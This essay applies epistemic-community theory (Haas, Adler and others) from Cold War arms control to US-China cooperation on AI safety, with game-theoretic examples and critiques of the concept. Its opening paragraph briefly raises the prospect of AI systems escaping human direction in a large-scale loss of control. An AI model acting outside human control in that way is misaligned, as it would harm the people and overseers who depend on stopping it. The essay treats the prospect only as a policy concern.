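# Epistemic Communities Between Rivals: Arms-Control Experts in the Cold War and AI Safety Researchers in the United States and China

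## What an epistemic community is

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each held nuclear weapons that could kill millions of the other's people, but neither had fought a nuclear war. Both had reasons to negotiate, but before they could bargain they had to know what they wanted. That depended on technical questions that experience could not settle, such as whether a defence against missiles would make a country safer or prompt its rival to build more missiles and leave both worse off. The United States and China now face a similar problem over advanced AI. Neither has lived through a large-scale loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Each has to decide how much it fears such an event before it can say what it would give up to prevent one.

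Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opens a special issue of *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. He argued that leaders turn to such networks when they are unsure, and that the networks can change what a government takes its interests to be. He criticised conventional theories of international relations for presuming that a state's interests, and the best way to pursue them, are clear. In the same issue, Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He traced the treaty's reasoning to a group of American experts whose ideas spread to the Soviet Union.

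### The nuclear background

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. It depends on having weapons that would survive the attack, which is why strategists worried so much about a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Deterrence is stable when neither side gains by striking first, because the other could still retaliate.

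An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence, which shoots down incoming missiles, helps a side that strikes first far more than a side that is attacked first. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two rivals have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and that one of them also has interceptors able to stop 80. If the other side fires all its missiles first, 920 warheads still arrive, so the defence achieves almost nothing. If the side with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground, the rival can fire back only 100, and the interceptors stop 80 of those. A rival who sees this has a reason to build more missiles, and perhaps to fire early in a crisis.

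Arms control keeps weapons but limits them to make war less likely, while disarmament gets rid of them. The two had different supporters, who could still work together. Adler records that scientists who generally favoured disarmament agreed to back arms control as a temporary measure.

Not every expert thought in terms of deterrence. In 1946 two Americans published opposite views of the atomic bomb. Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's "chief purpose must be to avert" wars from then on. William Borden thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and he expected the two sides to aim at military installations and spare each other's cities. Both men knew roughly the same facts about the weapon but disagreed about its consequences, and the later dispute over missile defence partly continued their disagreement.

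### The four features

Haas lists four things that members of an epistemic community share. The American arms controllers Adler studied, who included physicists, economists and professional strategists, illustrate all four.

The arms controllers shared a belief that preventing a nuclear war mattered more than being ready to win one. Haas calls such values principled beliefs, and they give members of an epistemic community a reason to act.

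They shared causal beliefs, or beliefs about what leads to what. The engineer Jerome Wiesner formed his as staff director of the Gaither study, a government-commissioned review of American defences in 1957. In a passage that Adler quotes, Wiesner recalled that the study had convinced him that no one could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. In his view, as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match the American effort, an enormous number of people would die whatever the size of the defence.

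They also shared tests of validity, which are criteria the members themselves set for weighing a claim. With no nuclear war to study, the arms controllers relied on theory, models and quantitative analysis, and they accepted a good model as evidence more readily than outsiders did. According to Adler, most senior American officers found these theories rather odd because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even target Soviet forces.

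The last feature is a common policy enterprise, which means that members apply their professional skill to a particular set of problems, presumably because they think this will make people better off. For the arms-control experts, the enterprise was negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

Real groups fit the definition loosely. Adler describes the community he studied as an aggregate of several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals, and he leaves open how much coherence a community needs. Haas includes natural scientists, economists, engineers and anyone else with a strong claim to a body of knowledge that society values. On his account, belief in particular pieces of knowledge holds a community together. A general faith in scientific method is too weak a bond, because people who share it can still interpret ambiguous data differently.

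### What sets it apart from other groups

Other groups also press their views on governments, and Haas separates them from epistemic communities by asking which of the features each one has. His scheme comes to this:

| Group | Shared causal beliefs | Shared values | Agreed knowledge base | Common policy interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Discipline or profession | yes | no | yes | no |
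| Interest group or social movement | no | yes | no | yes |
| Coalition of bureaucrats | no | no | no | yes |
| Legislators and government agencies | no | no | no | no |

Economists, for example, form a profession that shares methods and a body of knowledge but has no single view of how governments should use them. Keynesian economists could form an epistemic community, because they favour particular policies for reasons that follow from their theory. Bureaucracies differ from epistemic communities in motive. An agency works largely to preserve its mission and budget, whereas community members who take jobs there keep applying their causal beliefs to the policy they already favoured.

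The line between an epistemic community and an interest group is harder to draw, since both have policy goals. Haas argues that if anomalies undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would stay and find another argument. In his example of the politics of whaling, cetologists (scientists who study whales) formed the epistemic community, managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and environmentalists were a lobbying coalition.

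This test is good in principle but hard to use, because decisive anomalies are rare in policy debates and an expert who explains one away may be acting in good faith. The closest observed case in Haas's essay is that of atmospheric scientists employed by a company with a stake in the dispute over the ozone layer, who held to their scientific beliefs against the company's immediate economic needs. The case shows experts resisting pressure from an employer, but not giving up a cause because the evidence had turned against it, as the test requires.

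The yes-or-no answers in the table also leave out differences of degree. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that communities can be strong or weak, and expects the more cohesive ones to be more persuasive. She would look at how members are selected and trained, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and whether they share professional norms and a culture. She agrees with Haas that a whole profession cannot be an epistemic community, because the same profession may produce rival communities with different goals.

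### From uncertainty to office

Haas's causal argument begins with two forms of uncertainty, both of which the nuclear rivals faced. A state's success may depend on what other states choose to do, and its actions may have many consequences, only some of which anyone can estimate.

This kind of uncertainty creates a demand for interpretation. Leaders need an account of how a process works, how it connects with other processes and what is likely to follow if they act, more than they need raw data or guesses about the other side's intentions. For example, a photograph may show that a rival is building interceptors, but leaders need a theory to judge whether those interceptors make a first strike more tempting, and whether to respond by building their own, adding missiles or proposing a limit on both interceptors and missiles.

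Experts who can supply such an account may influence leaders in several ways. They can tell a government outright where its interests lie, or point to the features of a problem that matter and let officials draw their own conclusions. They can explain who would gain and lose from a decision, and how a measure in one field would affect another. They can also rule options out, leaving politicians to choose among those that remain, and Haas gives this form of influence considerable weight.

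Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. Haas thinks even these experts may end up moving policy in a direction the leader did not intend. Experts have less influence when they are divided. When the evidence is ambiguous and they split into factions, governments have tended to settle the matter on political grounds.

In the final stage, members of the community take up posts on advisory bodies, in regulatory agencies or in the secretariats of international organisations, and their way of seeing the problem becomes part of the routine there. Wiesner, for example, sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists who advised the White House. Once experts hold such posts, their influence can outlast the circumstances that got them there, and Haas suggests that cooperation may continue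 even after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted. Cross adds that a community may work inside the government from the start and still think independently, which weakens the objection that officials seldom listen to outsiders. In Adler's evolutionary account, political leaders select some of the experts' new ideas, which then persist and spread at home and abroad.

### Why shocks matter

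Leaders do not always notice when they don't understand an issue. Haas argues that it often takes a crisis or shock to overcome habit and institutional inertia and make them seek help. He says this is because politicians then find it harder to tell who their allies are and which strategy will keep them in power, and because standard procedures may stop working. Experts can also cause the shock themselves, when a scientific finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and the government.

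Organisation theorists expect leaders at such moments to defer to anyone with credible technical advice, while scholars of politics expect them to accept only advice that serves ends they already have. Haas replies to the second group that a leader in a real crisis may not know which course is in his own political interest, and that experts given authority in an emergency may keep it afterwards.

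Cross thinks this overstates the importance of crises. She argues that uncertainty is nearly constant in world politics, and that although governments may be more likely to consult experts after a crisis, the experts are not necessarily more likely to succeed. A group may need to establish itself before a crisis for anyone to listen to it during one. This last point seems right and is consistent with Haas's view, since a shock can help only those experts who are already in a position to advise. Her broader claim has a weakness, though, because constant uncertainty cannot explain why a government ignored its experts one year and took their advice the next.

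### National and transnational communities

A national epistemic community tries to influence mainly one government. A transnational one has members in several countries who share the same values, causal beliefs, ways of testing claims and policy aim. Haas expects transnational communities to have much more sustained and intense influence. He describes how a national community can become transnational as its ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contacts.

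Adler's arms controllers began as a national community. They developed their theory in the United States, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, and from there it reached the Soviet Union. Ideas can therefore pass between rivals even if no single community spans both from the outset. Experts from two hostile countries may also meet for years without coming to share a causal belief. Haas would take collaboration across borders as strong evidence of a transnational community only where the participants share a policy agenda and no material interest ties them together.

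Some of this contact happens in unofficial talks. In Track II talks, private citizens of rival states discuss policy. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join them in a private capacity, which lets the officials try out an idea without committing their governments to it.

Such meetings can matter even when both sides already hold the same view. Suppose Washington and Moscow each conclude privately that missile defences prompt rivals to build more missiles. This belief becomes common knowledge only when each knows that the other holds it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A government that accepts the argument but doubts that its rival does may keep building interceptors.

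The experts in an epistemic community need not be right. Haas concedes that such communities supply agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true, and says he is concerned with their political influence rather than the correctness of their advice. He expects beliefs to become more accurate as experts test them against one another over time, but does not guarantee it. As a warning, he cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the origins of the First World War, which describes how European soldiers and statesmen came to believe that the attacker had the advantage, and how that belief helped cause the war. Anyone could test one part of the arms controllers' theory by watching whether a rival added missiles after a defence was built, but only a war could test its claims about who would fire first in a crisis.

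## Adler's account of how an expert theory becomes a joint practice of rivals

Adler set out to explain how a theory that American experts developed for their own government became the basis of an agreement with a hostile one. *The emergence of cooperation* treats this as a kind of evolution, in which many ideas compete and a few change policy. The framework comes partly from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how scientific disciplines change. Toulmin distinguished the ideas in circulation at a given time, which he called units of variation, from the few that a discipline absorbs, which he called units of effective modification. In Adler's version, innovation, selection and diffusion turn some of the first into the second.

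| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Units of variation | Beliefs and proposals about a problem | A stock of rival ideas |
| Innovation | Scattered ideas from that stock | One shared account, with proposals for policy |
| Selection | Competing expert accounts | The account a government adopts |
| Diffusion | An account developed in one country | Similar reasoning among experts and officials in another |
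| Units of effective modification | Ideas that politics has selected and that have spread | A changed practice, such as an agreed limit on defences |

Ideas about nuclear weapons included Borden's view that a nuclear war could be won, Brodie's case for deterrence, total disarmament and world government. The arms controllers drew on several sources for their own account. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, the mathematical logician Albert Wohlstetter had studied how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, to analyse conflict and reciprocal restraint. Along with the physicists' doubts about defending cities, this work supported the view that each side is safer when the other's retaliatory force, as well as its own, can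 survive an attack.

Merit is only one factor in which account a government selects. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish translation of their joint conclusion to the 1992 special issue, Adler and Haas (2009) report that most of the successful communities held moderate, reformist views. Arms control, for example, was a compromise between doves who wanted general disarmament and hawks who wanted military superiority. Timing also mattered, because politicians accept advice more readily when circumstances have made it easier to follow. Adler and Haas think that rough equality in nuclear forces had this effect in both Washington and Moscow.

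Diplomacy also spreads ideas. Adler and Haas draw on Robert Putnam's description of diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with groups at home and with other governments at the same time. Domestic politics turns some experts' ideas into a national interest, and the government then presents that interest and the reasoning behind it in international negotiations.

The joint conclusion puts diffusion before selection and adds a last step, persistence. Both orders make sense for arms control. The American government had adopted the ideas before negotiating on the basis of them, whereas the ideas had to reach Moscow before they could be selected there. An idea must therefore be selected twice, in two quite different political systems, before rivals can practise it together.

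Adler and Haas use evolution as a metaphor, not as a formal model. In their account, governments shelve failed ideas and may come back to them, as Ronald Reagan did in the 1980s with the hope of a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. But Adler and Haas also argue that early choices restrict later ones, much as birds whose skeletons have evolved for flight cannot return to an earlier form. These two points are in some tension, because if rejected ideas stay available, a government can reverse a policy more easily than a species can reverse its anatomy.

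### What the theory claims

The framework could describe almost any policy that began as an idea, so Adler's more specific claims are of greater interest. He holds that leaders have no nuclear war to learn from, so they rely on experts' causal theories and models for what to expect in one and how to control it. One country's experts can develop those theories without foreign partners, and their government can base a proposal for an international agreement on them.

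Adler also claims that the ideas a government has selected can end up in the terms of a treaty with its rival. This conflicts with structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. If he is right, states can change their behaviour because they have come to understand a problem differently.

The claim about national origin is perhaps the riskiest. If Soviet experts had reached the same conclusions independently, American ideas might have given them a vocabulary, or some support in arguments at home, without changing their minds.

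### A science without data

Adler puts quotation marks around "scientific" when he describes the strategists' theories. The caution is reasonable, since the theories were about a war between two nuclear powers, which has never happened. Engineers can test an interceptor, but no one can test whether a frightened leader would launch first. Leaders had no experience of such a war either, so they were poorly placed to dispute the strategists' models.

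Even without data, a theory can help make itself true if governments act on it. Suppose both governments believe that defences provoke more missiles. If one builds interceptors, the other concludes that its deterrent is in danger and adds missiles. Both then take this as confirmation. If neither builds, each keeps a force that could retaliate, neither has much reason to fire early, and the calm also seems to confirm the theory. Adler and Haas even write that facts differ from theories in how much confidence people jointly place in them, not in objective truth. They add that beliefs about cause and effect matter in international politics because states share them, and not only because they are true.

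The opposite theory can confirm itself in the same way. Two governments that expect to fight and win a nuclear war will each build forces to strike first and see the other's preparations as proof that its own were wise. Adler and Haas allow for this. They think that when international politics has several possible equilibria (outcomes that no state has a reason to leave on its own), epistemic communities help determine which one states reach.

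Adler's account describes politics well in recognizing that some expectations come true because people share them. Drivers keep to the right, for example, because they expect other drivers to do so. Deterrence is partly like this, since it depends on what opponents expect of each other. But agreement between governments cannot make an interceptor hit its target, and a shared belief in stability would not stop an accidental launch.

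Decades without nuclear war are poor evidence for the arms controllers' theory, because they fit equally well with the simpler view that leaders on both sides were terrified and needed no theory to be cautious. Historians can also reason in a circle if they infer from a treaty that its negotiators believed the experts, and then use that belief to explain the treaty. Adler and Haas reply that the contributors to the 1992 issue took care to establish each community's beliefs separately from its actions, and from a time before it became involved in policy. This is a good answer for American strategists, many of whom published their arguments long before the treaty, but it is less helpful for political leaders, who seldom write down a causal theory before they act on it.

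### An American theory abroad

The theory could be fully self-confirming only if both sides acted on it, but it began on one side, in the American community Adler describes. According to Adler and Haas, Soviet experts followed American ideas and formed their own epistemic community, which then helped shape how Soviet leaders saw their country's security.

Scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. Such meetings could carry ideas between experts, but Adler credits the theory to a group of Americans. In their joint conclusion, Adler and Haas list the extent of the conferences' influence among the subjects still worth investigating.

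Adler also saw something hegemonic in the spread of American ideas to the Soviet Union. According to Adler and Haas, he thought so because the ideas grew out of the experts' own conception of American security. A Soviet official who adopted them would be judging his own country's safety in terms Americans had devised for theirs, even though no one had forced him to.

Adler and Haas's joint conclusion gives a more general reason to expect this. If a community gains power in only one country, its influence abroad depends on how much influence that country has. But they deny that the experts in any of their cases merely spoke for the dominant state. They cite Ethan Kapstein, who concluded from his study of banking that expert communities are most powerful when the leading state is in decline, and Miles Kahler, who found that economists and advisers at the International Monetary Fund supported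 policies in Peru that ran against American aims.

Neither example shows much about arms control, where the experts advised the American government and their theory became its negotiating position. Evidence that Soviet experts changed the theory, or used it to win concessions that Washington had not wanted to make, would be a better argument against hegemony.

### Why persuading one side is not enough

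A small game, which is not Adler's own, illustrates what has to happen after the theory reaches the other side. Two rivals each decide whether to build a missile defence or show restraint. Each number is the value a government places on an outcome, which depends on what it believes about defences.

| Outcome for the government choosing | It believes defences work | It believes defences only provoke more missiles |
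|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both show restraint | 3 | 4 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It shows restraint alone | 1 | 1 |

A government that believes defences work should build them whether or not its rival does. Building gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. Two such governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

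If the experts persuade one government that defences only provoke more missiles, joint restraint becomes its preferred outcome, but it still has to guess what the rival will do. If the rival shows restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well as building only when p is one half or more.

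If the rival still believes that defences work, it will build, so p is zero. The persuaded government gets 1 from restraint and 2 from building, so it builds too. The experts have completely changed one government's mind, but both sides still build.

Even persuading both governments may not be enough. Suppose each has come to prefer joint restraint but thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other has too. An unpersuaded rival would certainly build, so each government must put p, the chance that the other holds back, at no more than 0.4. That is too low for either to risk restraint, so both build.

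Each government can be fairly sure that the other has changed its mind and still do better by building. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is persuaded at 90 per cent, but thinks a persuaded rival has only a 50 per cent chance of trusting it enough to show restraint. Then p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and building is slightly better, at 2.45 against 2.35. If the chance of trust rises to 70 per cent, p becomes 0.63 and restraint is better, at 2.89 against 2.63. So the government's choice depends on what it thinks its rival believes about it, and the rival faces the same problem.

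Common knowledge that both sides are persuaded would remove these doubts about beliefs, though the example shows that less than certainty is enough. Even with common knowledge, if each side expects the other to build anyway, building remains the better choice for both, so they also need a reason to expect restraint, such as a treaty.

The threshold depends on the numbers. If restraint alone were worth 0 instead of 1, p would have to be at least two thirds. The example also assumes that a persuaded government still dislikes being the only one without a defence, perhaps because it is not quite certain that the theory is right. A government without this worry might value restraint alone above 2, and would then hold back whatever its rival did. Persuading one such government would stop it from building, but would not stop its rival.

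### Transparency and order

Announcing a change of mind does little to reassure a rival. In both columns of the table, a government does better when the other side shows restraint, whatever it chooses itself. A government that still believes in defences therefore has a reason to pretend it no longer does.

Adler and Haas argue that experts clarify what causes what in a given field and familiarise policymakers with how officials elsewhere reason their way to decisions. According to the abstract of the English original, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), this contributes to "the transparency of action" and to common expectations. In the game, such knowledge could make one government think the other more likely to show restraint. The most convincing evidence would be hard to fake, for example if officials had spent years defending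 the theory against their own armed forces, or had given up a programme because of it. A speech to foreign scientists would be weaker evidence because it demands much less of the officials.

Adler and Haas also think that when no dominant state imposes a world order, or one has only recently stopped doing so, states might build an order on shared beliefs about cause and effect and shared expectations of each other. They don't expect experts to run it, since states remain the legitimate source of policy. New orders may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that epistemic communities helped to create.

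Adler and Haas think the merit of such an order would depend largely on whether it rested on shared values and a moral vision or merely on the separate interests of states. Their caution is sensible, since two rivals could understand each other perfectly and use that understanding to divide the world between them.

### Weber's structural explanation

Another explanation of cooperation between the superpowers gives experts a much smaller part. Weber (1990), in *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons*, began from the realist view that states live in a system with no authority above them and differ in power but not in function. He argued that deterrence changed this system once the United States and the Soviet Union had widely deployed nuclear weapons and sophisticated delivery systems in the 1960s, though he agreed with realists that the discovery of nuclear weapons had not changed it by itself.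 The two countries acquired a function that no other state had, which he called "joint custodianship" of the system. This led to the détente of the 1970s, when tension between them eased.

Weber argues that the leaders were responding to a real change in their position, because neither country could protect its cities or industry from the other. Adler would reply that this vulnerability does not determine a government's policy. A government that knows it is vulnerable might accept the condition and negotiate, or spend heavily on trying to escape it. Weber's account better explains why cooperation grew after both countries had large forces that could survive an attack, while Adler's better explains why the two governments chose to limit defences, which had long seemed the natural answer to vulnerability.

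The two accounts are hard to test against each other, because each allows for the other's main point. Weber expects structural pressures to work partly through domestic politics and leaders' perceptions, so proof that experts had persuaded a leader would not refute him. Adler and Haas accept that equality in nuclear forces made the experts' advice easier to take.

The limits of détente are harder for both Weber and Adler to explain. Weber argues that détente was limited because leaders in Washington and Moscow did not always adjust to the new structure in parallel. Soviet leaders, for instance, described a statement of basic principles for relations between the two countries as détente's most important achievement, while the Americans mainly emphasized arms negotiations and the ABM Treaty. A structure that both countries faced cannot by itself explain that difference, so Weber has to turn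 to how leaders interpreted their situation, which is Adler's subject. But the difference is also awkward for Adler, because if the two governments had come to fully share the American theory, one would expect them to have given the treaty more similar importance.

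## Testing whether experts changed policy, and the main objections

Weber and Adler agree that the superpowers limited their missile defences but disagree about why. To choose between them, a historian would need to know what the two governments would have done without the experts, which no one can observe. Haas proposed an indirect method, which he called "straightforward but painstaking".

A researcher who follows Haas first identifies the community's members. Their names tend to recur on lists of delegates to international meetings, and among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats. Their early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures show what they believed. If they use mathematical models, the researcher can check whether the models share key variables. The researcher then traces what the members did, whom they reached and when. Finally, the researcher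 looks for outcomes, credible at the time, that the experts' influence ruled out, and for other explanations of what officials did.

The search for closed-off outcomes is easy to skip but important. If no one in a government was seriously considering a large missile defence, experts who argued against one changed nothing, however good their access was.

Haas also recommends two comparisons. The first is between one government's policies before, during and after the experts' activity. It can show whether the policy predated that activity and whether the experts' influence lasted, but it cannot rule out other causes that arose at the same time. If two rivals' forces become roughly equal while the experts are at work, for example, this comparison cannot separate the effects of that equality from the experts' influence.

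The second comparison is between countries where the experts were active and countries where they were not. If a shock such as a new weapon alarms every government but only those with active experts change course, alarm alone cannot be the reason. But the countries may differ in other ways, and a government that already leans towards negotiation is more likely to fund and consult such experts. Using both comparisons is better, because a competing explanation then has to explain both when and where policy changed. For nuclear arms control, though, there were only two superpowers to compare, and once American ideas began to reach Moscow, the Soviet Union could no longer reliably show what a country would do without them.

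Experts can also influence policy without producing an agreement. Haas mentions negotiations over international commodity arrangements, where the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed after experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains. A researcher who counted only treaties would miss the experts' part in this.

### Advisers chosen for their views

Suppose a president already wants to cancel a missile-defence programme because it costs too much. He appoints scientists who think the programme is dangerous, they advise him to cancel it, and he does. A researcher would find that the scientists shared beliefs, had good access to the president and recommended cancellation before he ordered it, even though he would have cancelled the programme without them.

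Something similar can happen between countries. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, describes her studies of hormones that farmers give to cattle. Experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and the two sides used these interpretations to justify different policies.

The best reply is to establish when the leader formed his preference. If his papers show that he favoured the policy before he met the experts, the experts gave him at most a justification for it. They may still have affected its details, which is why Haas expects advisers chosen to provide political cover to move policy somewhat. That seems plausible, but the researcher has to point to a detail that the leader would not otherwise have chosen.

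*Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Löblová, 2018) lists several reasons why officials ask for expert advice, including solving a pressing problem, gaining legitimacy and supporting a position. An official could have all of these reasons at once, so proof that a leader wanted political cover does not rule out that he also learned from the experts.

### Bargaining and interests

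James Sebenius raised a different objection in the 1992 special issue. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, he argued that scholars too often treat cooperation as something that either happens or does not, and so neglect how the parties divide the gains and whether they could have reached a better deal. In Dunlop's account of his argument, experts start with a "natural coalition" of people who believe them and must bargain with others to turn it into a "winning coalition". Their influence may then come from skilful bargaining as much as from knowledge.

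Persuasion by experts can explain why governments sign a treaty at all, even when bargaining explains its terms. In an example with invented values, two governments are considering two treaties that limit defences, and having no treaty is worth 0 to each government. At first both governments think that any limit would harm them, so each values both treaties at −1. Experts then persuade them that limits are useful. The first treaty is now worth 3 to one government and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 1 and 3. Because of the experts, both governments now prefer either treaty to none. Which one they sign depends on who needs a deal more, who can wait longer and what else they are negotiating.

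So a bargaining explanation is incomplete if it takes for granted that both governments wanted limits. But it may be enough if they wanted limits for reasons unrelated to the experts, such as cost. Haas concedes, drawing on John Ikenberry's study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War, that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested. He also accepts that although expert networks affect the form of a policy, how far states do what the experts prefer still depends strongly on the distribution of power.

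Experts may also give up parts of their advice to win allies, which makes their influence harder to test. Dunlop asks which of a community's beliefs are most likely to change in this way and notes that scholars have not settled the question. For a treaty, researchers can at least compare its terms with what the experts wrote before they sought allies.

### The missing failures

If scholars study only policies that experts wanted and got, they will find influence almost everywhere. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that experts campaign for a new policy in 20 countries and 5 adopt it, while in another 20 countries no experts campaign and 5 also adopt it. The experts made no difference, but someone who looked only at the first 5 adoptions would find that experts had campaigned before each one.

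In *Halted Diffusion*, Löblová (2016) tried to correct for this by including failures. She studied agencies for health technology assessment, which evaluate evidence on drugs, medical devices and other treatments, often to help governments decide what to pay for. Since the late 1980s, these agencies had spread to most of Western Europe but not to most of Central and Eastern Europe. Using documents and 77 interviews, she compared Poland, which set up an agency in 2005, with the Czech Republic, which debated one between 2011 and 2013 but did not create it.

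Poland and the Czech Republic both had an epistemic community that wanted an agency. In Löblová's account, such a community has to spread its views, gain access to decision-makers and then convince them. The Polish experts ran workshops and training for officials, and some gained influence in the health ministry. They persuaded the minister that assessment would help with two urgent problems, complying with a European directive and defining a basic package of health services. The Czech experts also had some influence, but Löblová found that policymakers there felt little need for their advice. She concludes that uncertainty alone isn't enough and that decision-makers must want expert input.

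This is a useful correction to Haas, who expected uncertain leaders to turn to experts. But it would be circular if the only evidence that a government wanted advice were that it took the advice. The Polish evidence avoids this, because the ministry's problem with the directive existed whether or not anyone proposed an agency. Still, two countries are a small sample, and their expert communities faced different circumstances, since the Polish one emerged around 2002 and the Czech one around 2011.

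Scholars have proposed so many other conditions for influence that almost any failure can be explained by one that wasn't met. Cross collects more than ten from earlier studies. For example, experts are supposed to do better when they enter a debate early, have access to all the top decision-makers, face poorly organised competitors, can rely on respected quantitative data, or address questions about nature rather than society. Nuclear strategy is a hard case by the last two standards, because it concerns how people would behave in a war that has never happened. Evidence of influence there would count for more than evidence from an easy case, such as European policy on acid rain, which Anthony Zito says he chose as a favourable test.

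### Whose knowledge is it?

The discussion so far has treated experts' knowledge as something a government accepts or ignores. Karen Litfin questioned this view in her study of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of her book, she found that the epistemic community approach gives only a partial picture. In her view, competing bodies of knowledge had power of their own in the negotiations, and knowledge and power affected each other.

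Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, makes a broader claim in *States of Knowledge* (2004), a collection she edited. She develops the idea of co-production, in which scientific knowledge shapes institutions and identities and is shaped by them. On this view, politics was already part of how the experts came to know what they knew, so one cannot describe their knowledge first and then ask how politics used it. For instance, a model of nuclear war that counts surviving missiles leaves out the question of whether either country should have them. The arms controllers' models could therefore make arms control look like a technical conclusion and disarmament like a mere preference.

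Dunlop cites survey research by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that the policy preferences of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union varied with their political values and their country, even though they shared a field of expertise.

Haas accepts that social conditions affect technical advice but denies that they affect all of it in the same way or permanently. He thinks researchers can detect this bias by studying the intellectual history of the experts' disciplines. He gives examples of experts who resisted pressure. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but would not say publicly that there were medical grounds against it. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating offered evidence that the Turin shroud was not Christ's.

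These examples show that experts can be honest when their findings are unwelcome. They answer Jasanoff less well, because her point also covers assumptions that experts do not know they are making. Experts could still influence governments if she is right, but their "shared knowledge" may include such assumptions. When experts from a rival country adopt a theory, a researcher should ask what else they adopted with it.

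### Too narrow and too loose

Cross argues that scholars have applied the idea of epistemic communities too narrowly, mostly to scientists and in single case studies, while Dunlop objects that they use the term too loosely. She found 638 works from 54 disciplines that cite Haas's 1992 introduction, but few of them identified a community by its four features. Most used the phrase as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

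Both are right, since one point is about the choice of cases and the other is about the use of a word. Cross would open the category to officials and to people whose expertise is not scientific, such as diplomats, and would pay more attention to professionalism and cohesion. She suggests that strong social ties can help a community overcome initial disagreements on substance and so persuade outsiders. But if its members still disagree about what causes what, they are not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and whatever persuades outsiders is not their shared knowledge. People from rival countries who have met for years may like and respect each other without agreeing on much.

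Dunlop thinks that for Haas, the distinctive features of an epistemic community are shared causal beliefs and shared tests of validity. Researchers can keep the definition usable by requiring both features while accepting physicists, generals or diplomats as members.

### Experts and the public

Some critics question whether experts should influence policy. Haas notes the argument that handing decisions to specialists limits the public's access to power. Writers such as Ivan Illich, Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford feared that reasoning about means would crowd out people's more fundamental interests. Others think specialists in one field may give bad advice because they neglect other disciplines or ignore what a policy is for. David Toke, whom Cross cites, doubts that experts are better than governments at solving complex problems.

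Politicians can still overrule experts. Löblová points out that they are selective about when and how they ask for expertise, and may not follow the details of an expert proposal even when they adopt it. But this gives the public a say only if voters can find out what officials decided and remove them, which Soviet citizens could not do. Even in a democracy, voters may learn of a secretly negotiated bargain only after their government has made it. The objection to rule by experts therefore remains a reason for openness, but it is not evidence against their influence, since it assumes they have a lot of it.

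### Why believe an expert about a rival?

Experts who advise on missile defence make claims about weapons, but those who return from a meeting with the other side also make claims about people, for example that the rival's officials have really changed their minds. Agreement among the experts is not enough to make such a claim credible. In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, Jasanoff writes that the credibility of science depends at least as much on the people and institutions that speak for it as on consensus among scientists. A government has to ask why these experts are vouching for its rival, and whether they would say the same thing if the claim were false.

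The political scientist Andrew Kydd studies this problem for mediators in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003). He models a dispute in which one government is content with the status quo and doesn't know whether its rival would rather fight than accept it. A mediator has some information about how bad the rival would find a war. She reports to the first government, which then makes an offer, and the rival accepts it or fights. She wants to avoid war and may also care about the terms.

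The result is that a mediator whose report could change the offer will tell the truth, whatever she has learned, only if she is biased towards the government she is talking to. The bias must be between a minimum and a maximum. A mediator who is neutral or favours the rival will not be credible about the rival's resolve.

Kydd's illustrative values show why neutrality fails. Suppose the mediator learns that the rival is more likely than not to back down. If she says so and the government believes her, it offers less, and by Kydd's formulas the chance of war is 20 per cent. If she claims instead that the rival is probably ready to fight, the government offers more, and the chance falls to about 3 per cent. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always warn that the rival will fight, and the government ignores her because it knows this.

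With the same parameter values, a mediator who dislikes war as much as the government does is credible if she cares about the government's share of the outcome between about 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as the government does. If she cares less than that, she exaggerates the rival's resolve in order to keep the peace. If she cares more, she understates the danger because she wants the government to concede less than it would choose to.

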